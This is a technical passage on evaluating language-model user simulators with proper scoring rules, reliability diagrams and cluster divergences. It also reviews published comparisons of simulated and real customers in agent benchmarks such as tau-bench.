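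A small percentage change could still be easy to detect if the score is not very noisy. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (Alexander, Coulon and colleagues, 2021) also measured error rates in simulations based on commodity prices, currencies and interest rates. Overall, the variogram score with p = 0.5 did better than the energy score and two other versions of the variogram score.

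The variogram score cannot detect a bias that adds the same amount to every part, because the gaps between parts stay the same. The score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and testers should use it alongside CRPS or the energy score.

One of the two scores can improve while the other worsens. Lakatos (2026), in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, calibrated wind forecasts separately at 129 German stations and combined them as if the stations were unrelated. CRPS fell by about 13% and the energy score by about 4%, but the variogram score worsened significantly. A developer who corrects simulated message lengths and complaint rates separately could distort the relationship between them in the same way. Meteorologists often restore such relationships by reordering the corrected values to match the rank order in the original ensemble or in past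 observations.

### Shuffling samples to isolate the links

A variogram score also depends on the spread of each part, so a bad score does not prove that the links between parts are wrong. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, isolated the effect of the links. They trained a diffusion model to predict weekly sea level at eight stations on the US East Coast and drew 500 samples for each of 184 starting dates. They then shuffled the 500 values at each station independently. This kept the same set of values at each station but removed the links between stations, so any change in a score came from losing those links.

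At all four forecast ranges, from two to 12 weeks, the model had a better CRPS than random draws from past years but a worse variogram score. The energy score did not reveal this failure. It was better than that of the random draws at short ranges and not significantly worse at long ones, and the shuffle hardly changed it.

The shuffle made the variogram score clearly worse, so the links the model had learned were better than none. They were still not good enough for the model to match the random draws, which have realistic links because each is a real week. The largest deficit was between Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98.

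More training data did not close the gap. In a simplified model of the atmosphere with 40 variables, Howard and Barnes increased the training data from the equivalent of 0.7 years to 170 years. Five days ahead, both CRPS and the variogram score improved, but a gap remained. Ten days ahead, CRPS kept improving while the variogram score stayed about as good as the reference. They also ran the system's true equations from slightly different starting points, with the spread matched to the diffusion model's. This gave a ratio of variogram skill to CRPS skill of 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the diffusion model. Nobody has such equations for people, and sea levels may be a poor guide to conversations, but the result is a reason not to assume that a simulator that scores well on separate features has learned how they go together.

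The same shuffle can be used on simulated customers. For each case, the tester randomly reassigns the numbers of clarifying questions among the samples and recalculates the variogram score. If the score improves, the simulator's links between the number of questions and the customer's other behavior are less accurate than having no links at all.

### Charts for a simulated customer

No one appears to have published multivariate rank histograms for language-model user simulators, so the following procedure is a proposal. Suppose a tester has 200 recorded conversations in which an agent refused a refund.

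1. For each case, give the simulator only what came before the customer's response to the refusal. A goal summarized from the whole conversation may give away part of the outcome.
2. Generate 19 continuations using the same version of the agent that the real customer dealt with, since a different agent would elicit different behavior.
3. Measure the number of turns, the number of clarifying questions and the turn of the first complaint in all 20 conversations. Customers who never complain can rank after all those who do, with ties broken at random. For scores based on distances, "never" needs a numerical value, and an extreme one would dominate the result.
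4. Draw a histogram for each feature, one for the average of the three after rescaling, and one for the difference between each pair.

For simplicity, suppose the rescaled features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, so customers who talk for longer tend to ask more questions and complain later. One faulty simulator gets each feature's distribution right but generates the three features independently. Another has the right correlations but only 71% of the right standard deviation. The table shows the expected share of real outcomes in the lowest and highest tenths combined, given very many samples. A correct simulator would have 20% in every chart.

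| Histogram | Missing links | Too little spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each feature alone | 20% (flat) | 36% (U) |
| Average of the three | 36% (U) | 36% (U) |
| Turns minus questions | 7% (dome) | 36% (U) |

The two simulators produce identical charts of the average. A developer who saw only that chart might make every feature more varied, which would improve the second simulator but spoil three correct distributions in the first. The chart of turns minus questions differs between the simulators. Real customers who take many turns also tend to ask many questions, so turns minus questions varies less for them than in a simulator that generates the two counts independently.

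### Using text embeddings

Three features leave out most of a conversation. A tester who does not know which features matter could instead use a *text embedding*, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The tester can then compute the energy score directly from the embeddings of real and simulated messages.

A *kernel score* uses similarity instead of distance. For a similarity function k that meets certain mathematical conditions,

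S(P, y) = E k(X, X′) − 2 E k(X, y),

where X and X′ are independent samples from the simulator's distribution P. The score is good (low) when the samples are similar to the real outcome but not needlessly similar to one another. If k is 1 for identical outcomes and 0 otherwise, the kernel score is the Brier score minus 1. Gruber and Buettner (2023), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, point out that one real outcome per case is enough. The related *maximum mean discrepancy* compares two distributions and cannot be calculated from a single real answer. Their own experiments with text embeddings estimated how uncertain language models were about answers to factual questions, and did not involve simulated users.

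The kernel score depends heavily on the similarities the embedding assigns. Suppose 60% of customers accept a refusal and 40% argue, but a simulator always accepts. If two replies of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9 and replies of different kinds have 0.1, the simulator's expected score is 0.256 worse than that of a simulator that matches the 60/40 split. If the similarity between an acceptance and an argument is instead 0.85, perhaps because both mention the same order, and the other value stays at 0.9, the difference shrinks to 0.016.

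When Mehri and colleagues embedded whole conversations, or only the users' messages, all 24 of their simulators looked close to real users. The simulators had been given goals taken from the real conversations, so both sets covered the same subjects. The researchers then had a language model describe how each user behaved and embedded the descriptions instead, which revealed much larger gaps. A simple classifier could separate the real users' descriptions from a simulator's with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. This method can detect only differences in behavior that appear in the descriptions.

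Embeddings also discard details of the wording. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) studies measures that group embeddings into clusters and compare how often real and generated texts fall in each. Rearranging a text's sentences noticeably affected its cluster, but deleting every "a" and "the" made little difference. The paper also shows that the KL divergence between two distributions of texts is the divergence between their cluster frequencies plus a term for differences within clusters. The cluster-based measures ignore that term, so a simulator can match every cluster's frequency and still write the wrong texts within each cluster.

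### Proper for embeddings, not for texts

A proper score remains proper when it is applied to a transformed outcome. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) uses this principle to build scores for chosen features. A simulator with the correct distribution over texts therefore gets the best expected score in embedding space, but so does any other simulator that produces the same distribution of embeddings. If an embedding completely ignored articles such as "the", leaving them out of every simulated customer's messages would not worsen the score.

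The choice of similarity function can discard even more. Cosine similarity, a common choice, is the dot product of two embeddings after each is rescaled to length 1. With a dot product as k, the kernel score depends only on the average of the simulator's embeddings. If half of the real customers are furious and half are delighted, a simulator whose customers are all lukewarm could tie with a correct simulator if the two have the same average embedding. The energy score on the same embeddings would distinguish them.

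A more transparent mapping turns the text into answers to a list of questions. In *Elicitation GPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) had a language model record whether a text agrees with, disagrees with or does not address each point on a list, then applied a proper score to those answers. They used this method to grade students' peer reviews of homework. For customers, the points could include "asks for a manager" and "accepts the explanation". This mapping also discards most of the text, but a tester can see what it leaves out by reading the list.

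### Published comparisons of real and simulated users

Published work on simulated users has mostly compared whole collections of conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) labels conversations on eight dimensions. For four of them, including intent and emotion, it measures the total variation distance between the real and simulated frequencies, one dimension at a time. Measured this way, the simulated customers at the start of this section would have a distance of zero on both message length and complaints.

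*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compares people's messages with generated ones using MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 based on clusters of text embeddings. The clusters can capture some combinations of features. For example, messages that are both long and angry may form their own cluster. But pooling the messages discards the link between each message and its case. A simulator that swapped the behavior of first-time and repeat callers could still match the pooled messages perfectly if the two groups were the same size.

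Ranking each real message among the samples generated for the same case would reveal that swap. Kang and colleagues generated eight messages for each of 4,185 points in recorded conversations, so their data should already be enough for this test.

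## Finding behaviors a simulator misses or overproduces

A simulator can omit a rare behavior completely with almost no effect on its average score. Testers can find the omission more directly by sorting outcomes into types of behavior, adding up the simulator's predicted probability of each type over all cases, and comparing each total with the number of people who behaved that way.

Suppose a company refuses refunds to 200 customers, and a simulator gives each of them a probability of accepting, arguing or leaving. (The numbers are invented.)

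| Reaction | Sum of predicted probabilities | Observed customers | Standard deviation by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts | 150 | 120 | 6.1 |
| Argues | 38 | 50 | 5.5 |
| Leaves | 12 | 30 | 3.4 |

If the predicted probabilities pᵢ are correct and the cases are independent, the observed count has mean Σpᵢ and variance Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The last column assumes that every customer has the same probability, which gives the largest variance for a given sum. The simulator predicts 12 departures, but 30 customers left, which is more than five standard deviations above the prediction. The excess of arguments is only about two standard deviations and could be due to chance.

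When the simulator gives K samples per case instead of probabilities, the tester adds up the share of samples in each mode. This multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/K, so two or three samples per case are enough to compare totals usefully.

### Reliability diagrams

A simulator's total can be correct even when its individual predictions are wrong. The next table describes another simulator, which assigns each of the same 200 customers one of five probabilities of arguing.

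| Predicted chance of arguing | Customers | Argued | Observed frequency | After pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80 | 12 | 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 50 | 15 | 30% | 26% |
| 30% | 30 | 6 | 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 45% |

The predictions add up to 51 arguments, and 50 customers argued. But only 45% of the customers with a predicted chance of 70% argued. A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency of a mode against its predicted probability. For a calibrated simulator, the points lie near the diagonal. Here they rise more slowly than the diagonal, which means the simulator exaggerates the differences between customers.

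Most simulators produce more than five distinct probabilities, so testers usually group nearby ones into bins. The choice of bins can change the result. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows this with 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Using 9, 10 or 11 equal bins on the same forecasts gives three very different diagrams.

Their alternative, called CORP, lets the data determine the bins. It assumes that a higher predicted probability should never go with a lower true frequency, and applies a method called isotonic regression:

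1. Sort the cases by predicted probability and calculate the observed frequency at each distinct value.
2. Wherever the frequency falls as the prediction rises, pool the neighboring groups and give them their joint frequency.
3. Repeat until the frequencies never fall.

In the table, the frequency falls from 30% to 20% between the second and third groups. Pooling them gives 21 arguments among 80 customers, or 26%, so the diagram is flat across both groups. If a simulator gets the order of customers backward, pooling continues until the whole diagram is flat.

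Dimitriadis and colleagues add *consistency bands* to show how far chance could move the line. The tester repeatedly draws artificial outcomes from the simulator's probabilities, recalculates the diagram each time, and shades the middle 90% of the results. If the predictions were correct, the 20 customers in the last row would produce between 11 and 17 arguments about 92% of the time, so 9 is suspiciously low. The bands assume independent cases, so they are too narrow when the same people appear repeatedly.

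A diagram made from a few samples per case can make a perfect simulator look overconfident. If every customer has a 25% chance of arguing, a perfect simulator's ten samples will contain no arguments in about 6% of cases and at least five in about 8%. Real customers argue 25% of the time in both groups, so the diagram is flat, as it would be for an overconfident simulator. To allow for this, the tester can set aside one sample per case, treat it as the outcome, and make a second diagram with the remaining samples as the forecast. If the simulator is accurate, the real outcomes should give a similar diagram when plotted against the same remaining samples.

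### Splitting the Brier score

CORP also divides the average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

*Uncertainty* is the score of a forecast that gives everyone the overall frequency. In the example, this score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. *Discrimination* is how much better the pooled frequencies in the last column score than this constant forecast. *Miscalibration* is how much worse the simulator's original probabilities score than the pooled frequencies. In older versions of the split, discrimination is called "resolution" and miscalibration is called "reliability".

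The simulator in the example scores 0.1885 and the pooled frequencies score 0.1772, so miscalibration is 0.0113. Discrimination is 0.0103. The simulator has some ability to tell customers apart, but its miscalibration outweighs that benefit, so it scores slightly worse than the constant forecast. Its developer should first correct the probabilities. If miscalibration were near zero and discrimination low, the simulator would need better information about each customer, or better use of what it has.

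Miscalibration calculated this way is never negative, so even a perfect simulator gets a positive value by chance. With the predictions in the example, that value would average at most about 0.005. Estimating the probabilities from ten samples per case could add as much as about 0.02, enough to obscure the result.

The rain forecasts show how the parts can point in different directions.

| Forecast for Niamey | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
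| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Past frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

Uncertainty is 0.244 for all four forecasts. The raw ensemble scores worse than a constant forecast, but it distinguishes wet days from dry ones better than past frequencies do. The correction removed most of the ensemble's miscalibration but also some of its discrimination.

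### Missing from the samples or from the simulator

A simulator may still be able to produce a behavior that is absent from an ensemble of its samples. If it gives a customer a 5% chance of leaving, 32 samples will contain no departures 0.95³², or about 19%, of the time. A tester needs 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one departure. Showing with 95% confidence that the simulator's probability of a departure is below 1% takes 299 samples with no departures.

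Even a perfect simulator will omit some of what people do in a limited number of samples. If 60% of customers accept a refusal, 25% argue and 15% leave, ten samples from the correct distribution will not include the customer's actual reaction in about 9 in 200 cases. Many more omissions than that would indicate a fault.

Pooling samples across cases also helps. If 200 cases with ten samples each contain no departures, the simulator's average probability of leaving is probably below 0.15%. To investigate a single case, the tester can generate several hundred more samples, since simulating a customer takes little compute. If the tester picked the case because the real customer left, a low simulated probability of leaving does not by itself show a fault, because some people do improbable things.

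### How many people it takes to observe a rare behavior

Real customers are harder to obtain. With 150 independent cases, a behavior that 2% of people show will appear at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. But if there are 50 different behaviors, each shown by 2% of people, on average two or three of them will not appear in the 150 cases.

Seeing a behavior once is weak evidence of how common it is. Even if three of 150 customers threaten legal action, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 6%.

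It takes more cases to detect that a simulator produces a behavior too rarely. Suppose the true rate is 2% and the simulator's is 0.5%. In 340 cases, the simulator predicts an average of 1.7 occurrences, while the true average is 6.8. Rejecting the simulator if the real data contain at least five occurrences detects the fault about 81% of the time and wrongly rejects a correct simulator about 3% of the time. If the simulator's rate is 1% instead, a test of similar power needs about 850 cases.

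Overproduced behaviors can be easier to detect than missing ones. If none of 150 real customers shows a behavior, its true rate is probably below 2%, so a simulator that produces it 5% of the time does so too often.

### Comparing 24 simulators with real users

A list of modes written in advance can leave out behaviors nobody thought of. Mehri and colleagues instead grouped similar conversations automatically. They selected 10,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with AI assistants. The user wanted working code in 5,000 of them and a piece of writing in the other 5,000.

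A language model summarized the user's goal in each real conversation. Each of the 24 simulators received that goal and conversed with an assistant, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Another model then described the behavior of every real and simulated user on six facets. Four were how the user made requests, responded to the assistant, gave context and communicated. The other two were standard classifications of what each message does, such as rejecting a suggestion or thanking the assistant.

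The researchers embedded these descriptions, sorted the real and simulated ones together into 500 clusters, and calculated the share of each population in each cluster. If P(c) is the real share of cluster c and Q(c) is the simulated share, their two main measures are

forward KL = Σ P(c) log(P(c)/Q(c)),

backward KL = Σ Q(c) log(Q(c)/P(c)).

Forward KL is large when a simulator rarely does something that real users often do, which the researchers call low *recall*. Backward KL is large when a simulator often does something that real users rarely do, which they call low *precision*. Suppose that after a refusal, 60% of real customers accept it, 25% argue and 15% leave, while 74% of simulated customers accept it, 25% argue and 1% leave. Forward KL is then 0.28 and backward KL is 0.13.

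A third measure, Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, compares each population's distribution with the average of the two. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 0.69 when they don't overlap. The researchers matched each conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal, to see how different two groups of real users would look.

| User | Coding: forward | Coding: backward | Coding: JS | Writing: forward | Writing: backward | Writing: JS |
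| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other real users | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.246 | 0.482 | 0.471 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.248 | 0.482 | 0.489 | 0.479 |
| humanlm-opinion | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.247 | 0.514 | 0.519 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.328 | 0.388 | 0.349 | 0.392 | 0.424 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.438 | 0.430 | 0.427 | 0.605 | 0.608 | 0.613 |
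| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.584 | 0.591 | 0.608 | 0.630 | 0.642 | 0.660 |

On coding, the best simulators' JS divergence was about nine times that of other real users. UserLM-8b did best on writing, where its divergence was about 20 times that of other real users. It was trained on WildChat, so it may have learned from some of the test conversations. UserLM-8b and humanlm-opinion, both small, were the only models trained specifically to simulate users.

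Larger models were not reliably better. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the 70-billion-parameter one on both tasks. In one preliminary comparison, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model simulated writers slightly better before its assistant training than after (0.557 against 0.609; lower is better).

When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated coding users, the clusters with mostly real users contained terse, businesslike messages and bare commands, while those with mostly simulated users contained greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. The simulator's instructions said that users tend to be lazy because typing takes effort, but this was apparently not enough to prevent the difference. The model requested alternatives and reported errors about as often as real users did.

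### How far to trust the clusters

To check the clusters, 15 graduate students looked at 25 sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out. They were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This is good evidence that the clusters group similar descriptions. But the students did not see the conversations, so the test does not show whether the descriptions are accurate. The ranking of simulators changed little with other embedding models or with anywhere from 50 to 2,000 clusters.

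The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. For any two distributions, JS divergence is at most a quarter of the sum of forward and backward KL, yet in the table it is about as large as each of them. The likely cause is smoothing, which Mehri and colleagues applied with a constant of 1/500 to avoid division by zero in empty clusters. If they added the constant to each cluster's share rather than its count, a behavior that a simulator never produced would be given a probability of 0.1%, and both KL figures would shrink considerably. The figures would still be useful for comparing simulators, but would understate how much behavior is missing.

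The number of conversations also affects the JS divergence. If two sets of 5,000 conversations come from the same population and the 500 clusters are equally common, chance produces a divergence of about 0.026. The gap between the two groups of real users is therefore about what chance would produce. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) applies the same method to 700 conversations, still with 500 clusters. With 700 in each set, chance would produce about 0.22. A tester with so few conversations should use fewer clusters, or at least compare real users with other real users on a sample of the same size.

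Even with 5,000 conversations, the reference, which is the JS divergence between the two groups of real coders, varies by facet. It was 0.32 for one of the two classifications of messages and 0.03 for communication style. A simulator's divergence of 0.5 is therefore much weaker evidence of a flaw on the first facet than on the second.

Some of the measured gap may come from the setup. The real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to Qwen, and people behave differently with different assistants. The goal summaries also left out background that the real users had.

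### Combining simulators

If simulators miss different behaviors, using several could cover more of them. Mehri and colleagues tested this by choosing one of two simulators at random for each conversation. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lowered JS divergence on coding from 0.246 for the better of the two alone to 0.226. On writing, the divergence fell only from 0.466 to 0.459. Combining gemma-4-31B-it and Claude Haiku 4.5, which behave similarly, gave 0.346 on coding, worse than Gemma's 0.297 alone.

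An equal mixture's JS divergence is never higher than the average of its two parts, so beating only the weaker simulator is not a meaningful improvement. The gains over the better simulator are real but small, probably because most of the models tend to produce the same behaviors. JS divergence was below 0.10 in 30% of comparisons between simulators.

In *Mine, Sample, Render*, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) had a model compare small groups of real coding conversations and list the attributes on which users differed. They then sampled combinations of these attributes at realistic frequencies and told the simulator to follow them. With GPT-5.5, JS divergence fell from 0.517 to 0.309, and *coverage*, the share of real clusters with at least one simulated user, rose from 63% to 78%. Giving the model a ready-made persona instead reduced coverage to 59%. Because one simulated user is enough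 to cover a cluster, coverage rises with the number of simulations and doesn't measure whether a behavior is common enough.

### Right totals, wrong people

All these comparisons pool the cases, so they can miss a simulator that swaps the behavior of first-time and repeat callers. A reliability diagram reveals the swap. In the earlier example, 90% of first-time callers and 30% of repeat callers accept a refusal, so only 30% of the callers who the simulator predicts have a 90% chance of accepting would accept. The simulator's Brier score is 0.51, which splits into 0.27 for miscalibration, 0 for discrimination and 0.24 for uncertainty.

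*Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (Baattrup et al., 2026) discusses the same problem in particle physics, where researchers reconstruct a quantity for each collision and then study its distribution across all collisions. A model penalized until its pooled distribution looks right can still assign values to the wrong collisions. The paper recommends checking each case's CRPS, the pooled distribution, and calibration.

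Their test problem shows why one check is not enough. The hidden number is equally likely to be anywhere from −5 to 5, and the model receives only its square plus noise, which does not reveal the sign. A model that always answers 0 has the lowest typical squared error, but its pooled answers are all 0 instead of being spread evenly from −5 to 5. A model that ignores its input and draws evenly from that range would match the pooled distribution and be calibrated, but its CRPS would be 1.67, compared with 1.29 for the best model in the experiment (lower is better).

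Pooled measures can reward a fault. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users who work with an AI agent on things like web apps and games. One fault was ending the session too early. Their normal simulator sent more messages than real users did, so cutting its sessions short brought the average session length and the mix of messages closer to the real ones and raised the corresponding scores. A measure that compared each simulated session with that of the real user it represented did detect the fault, but it gave the uncut session the better score in only 56% of pairs.

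A simulator can match overall behavior better than another but predict individual actions less accurately. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with real sessions on a large Asian shopping platform. SimUSER matched the distribution of session endings much better than Customer-R1, with a JS divergence of 0.07 compared with 0.28. But SimUSER predicted the shopper's next action correctly only 17% of the time, compared with 31% for Customer-R1. These percentages measure only accuracy, so they do not settle which simulator is better at simulating individuals.

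Zhao and colleagues also compare real and simulated shoppers within groups, such as people who buy often and people who rarely buy. This comparison would expose a simulator that swapped the behavior of two groups, and it does not require predicting any one person's next click.

### Clusters chosen after seeing the data

Automatic clustering can find behaviors that a tester did not anticipate, but it also produces apparent differences by chance. Suppose 5,000 real and 5,000 simulated conversations come from identical populations and fall into 500 equally common clusters. About 80 clusters will still have at least twice as many conversations from one source as from the other. A tester who describes those clusters could convincingly report that the simulator misses some behaviors and invents others when it does neither.

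The gaps that Mehri and colleagues found are far too large for chance to explain, but any particular behavior on their lists could still be there by chance. To check, the tester can form and name the clusters using half of the cases, then assign the other half to the same clusters and count again. All conversations from one person should go in the same half. With hundreds of clusters to compare, the tester should also use a stricter significance level, as when comparing several histograms.

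Clustering real and simulated users together also lets each simulator influence the clusters used to judge it. A simulator with an unusual verbal habit may get several clusters of its own, while more important real behaviors share one. When comparing simulators or versions of one simulator, it is safer to define the clusters once from real conversations and keep them fixed. The tester then needs an extra category for simulated conversations far from every cluster, or behaviors found only in the simulator will be counted as the nearest real ones.

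## Simulated users in tests of AI agents

A simulated customer's mistakes matter most when they change the grade of the agent being tested. Researchers can measure this effect on τ-bench, a forerunner of the τ³-Bench suite described earlier, by replacing the simulated customer with a person and keeping the agent, tasks and grading the same.

### How τ-bench runs a simulated customer

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the store has no full-size backlit keyboard with clicky switches, they want to exchange only the thermostat. The test has four steps:

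1. A language model receives these instructions and plays the customer. The agent receives the store's policies and tools for reading and changing its database, but not the customer's instructions.
2. The two exchange messages until the simulated customer ends the conversation.
3. A program compares the final database with the one correct result and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer had to be told.
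4. The agent passes if both checks succeed.

This task is easier if the simulated customer mentions the fallback in the first message, and a good agent can fail if the customer forgets it.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer. The same GPT-4o agent passed 67.0% of the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports a wider range for a GPT-5.5 agent, from 64.4% to 79.6%.

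The agent's pass rate is also a poor guide to the quality of the simulator. In the telecom tasks of *UserProxyBench*, the agent had the same pass rate, 94.7%, with two simulated customers that scored 0.474 and 0.737 for how well they followed their own instructions. The agent's pass rate fell by about 52 percentage points on average when a simulated customer strayed from its goal, but by only about 4 when it made the most common kind of simulator mistake.

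### People in the customer's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers. (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, who planted faults in simulated users, are a different team.) Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers.

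The User-Sim Index averages six scores, each from 0 to 100. Four cover behavior: communication style, how much information the customer gives and how early, clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth compares a model's ratings of the agent with ratings from the people who talked to the agent. The sixth compares the agent's success rate with simulated customers to its success rate with real ones. The table shows the simulator with the highest index and one that did unusually well on the sixth score.

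| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

The first column compares groups of people with each other. Its score for ratings, 97.4, is probably not comparable with the models' scores. Each person rated only their own conversation, so the score seems to compare group averages. Without ratings, there would still be a gap, with people scoring 91.7 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scoring 76.4.

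Communication style accounts for about 40% of the gap. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and polite phrases in 15.3%, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, one person typed only those. GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number.

The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the real customers and with up to 77.8% of the simulated ones. Most general-purpose models made the tasks too easy when they played the customer. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* similarly finds that simulated users fail to reproduce the friction that real users bring to conversations. But the agent succeeded less often with the four models trained to simulate users or sound human than with real customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following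 complex instructions.

More realistic instructions did not solve the problem. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back, and show uncertainty and frustration. On 50 tasks, its rate of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But its rate of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

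The human data are also limited because the participants were acting out a customer's problem and had no refund of their own at stake. The researchers kept only the conversations that a GPT-5 judge accepted as good role-play. In a check on 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted, so it may have removed some genuine but untidy behavior.

Success here also means passing the program's check. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures.

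### What the Dice score and calibration error compare

The four behavioral scores use the *Sørensen–Dice coefficient*. For a feature with value M for the simulator and H for people, it is

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49.0% of its messages and people used them in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. The inputs are averages over many conversations, so the coefficient can miss a lack of variety. Suppose half of real customers always write 6-word messages and half always write 20-word messages, while every simulated customer always writes 13-word messages. The simulator gets 100 for average length, for the share of very short messages, and for the variation in length within a conversation, because the averages match and the other two measures are zero for both real and simulated customers.

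The coefficient also exaggerates small differences in rare behavior. In the test with more realistic instructions, the original simulator got a score of 0 for never asking for clarification, although people did so in only 0.8% of messages.

Comparing whole distributions can directly reveal a lack of variety. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, gave six language models a reading test that 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren had taken, and told the models to answer like a typical fifth-grader. One group of real children averaged 68.7%, with widely spread scores, while the models averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%, with scores clustered near the top. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from that group's scores was 0.634 to 0.773 for the models, 0.518 for random guessing, and 0.006 for a second group of children.

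The *expected calibration error* (ECE) in these studies of agents is different from calibration as defined earlier. Researchers sort tasks into bins by difficulty and calculate

ECE = Σ wᵦ |sᵦ − hᵦ|,

where sᵦ is the agent's success rate with simulated users in bin b, hᵦ is its success rate with people, and wᵦ is the bin's share of the data. The measure compares two averages and does not test a predictive distribution. If people always succeed at one task and fail at another in the same bin, while simulated users do the reverse, the error is zero. It also ignores everything the customer did except through its effect on success.

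As the table shows, this error may reveal little about behavior. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ECE was 0.081, the same as the average between groups of people, but its behavior was much less humanlike than DeepSeek-V3.1's. Trained simulators can also reach low values, such as the 0.069 that *MIMESIS* (2026) reports.

A tester could use the same conversations to check the simulator's probabilities. The share of simulated runs in which the agent succeeds on a task is a forecast of whether the agent will succeed with each person who attempts that task, so the tester can give it a fair Brier score. Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran each model three times per task, which is enough to compute one. This would test forecasts of the agent's success, but not of the customer's replies.

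### Errors by difficulty and dialect

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person attempted 4 of 18 retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then took three tasks for each number of successful runs, from zero to five.

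The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, compared with 50% in the simulated runs, and the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks it had always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. The researchers conclude that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy.

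Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the same five runs were used both to select the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. An agent may fail a task five times by chance. If true success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, tasks with no successes in five runs have an average true rate of 14%, and those with five successes have an average of 86%. A perfect simulator would then have a calibration error of about 8.6 points. The reported gaps are larger, but each level contains only three tasks.

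Another result suggests that the difficulty levels are noisy. When the researchers asked the simulated customers to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level. Assuming again that success rates are evenly spread, repeating the original runs without any change would also move about 11.

The differences between groups of people are more reliable, since everyone's tasks came from the same set. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The study kept only white participants in the first group and only Black participants in the second, so it cannot separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

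A simulator that uses one success rate for all customers cannot match both American groups. Giving the simulated customer a name and city reduced the calibration error for India by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenya by 8.6, so it did not reliably represent different groups.

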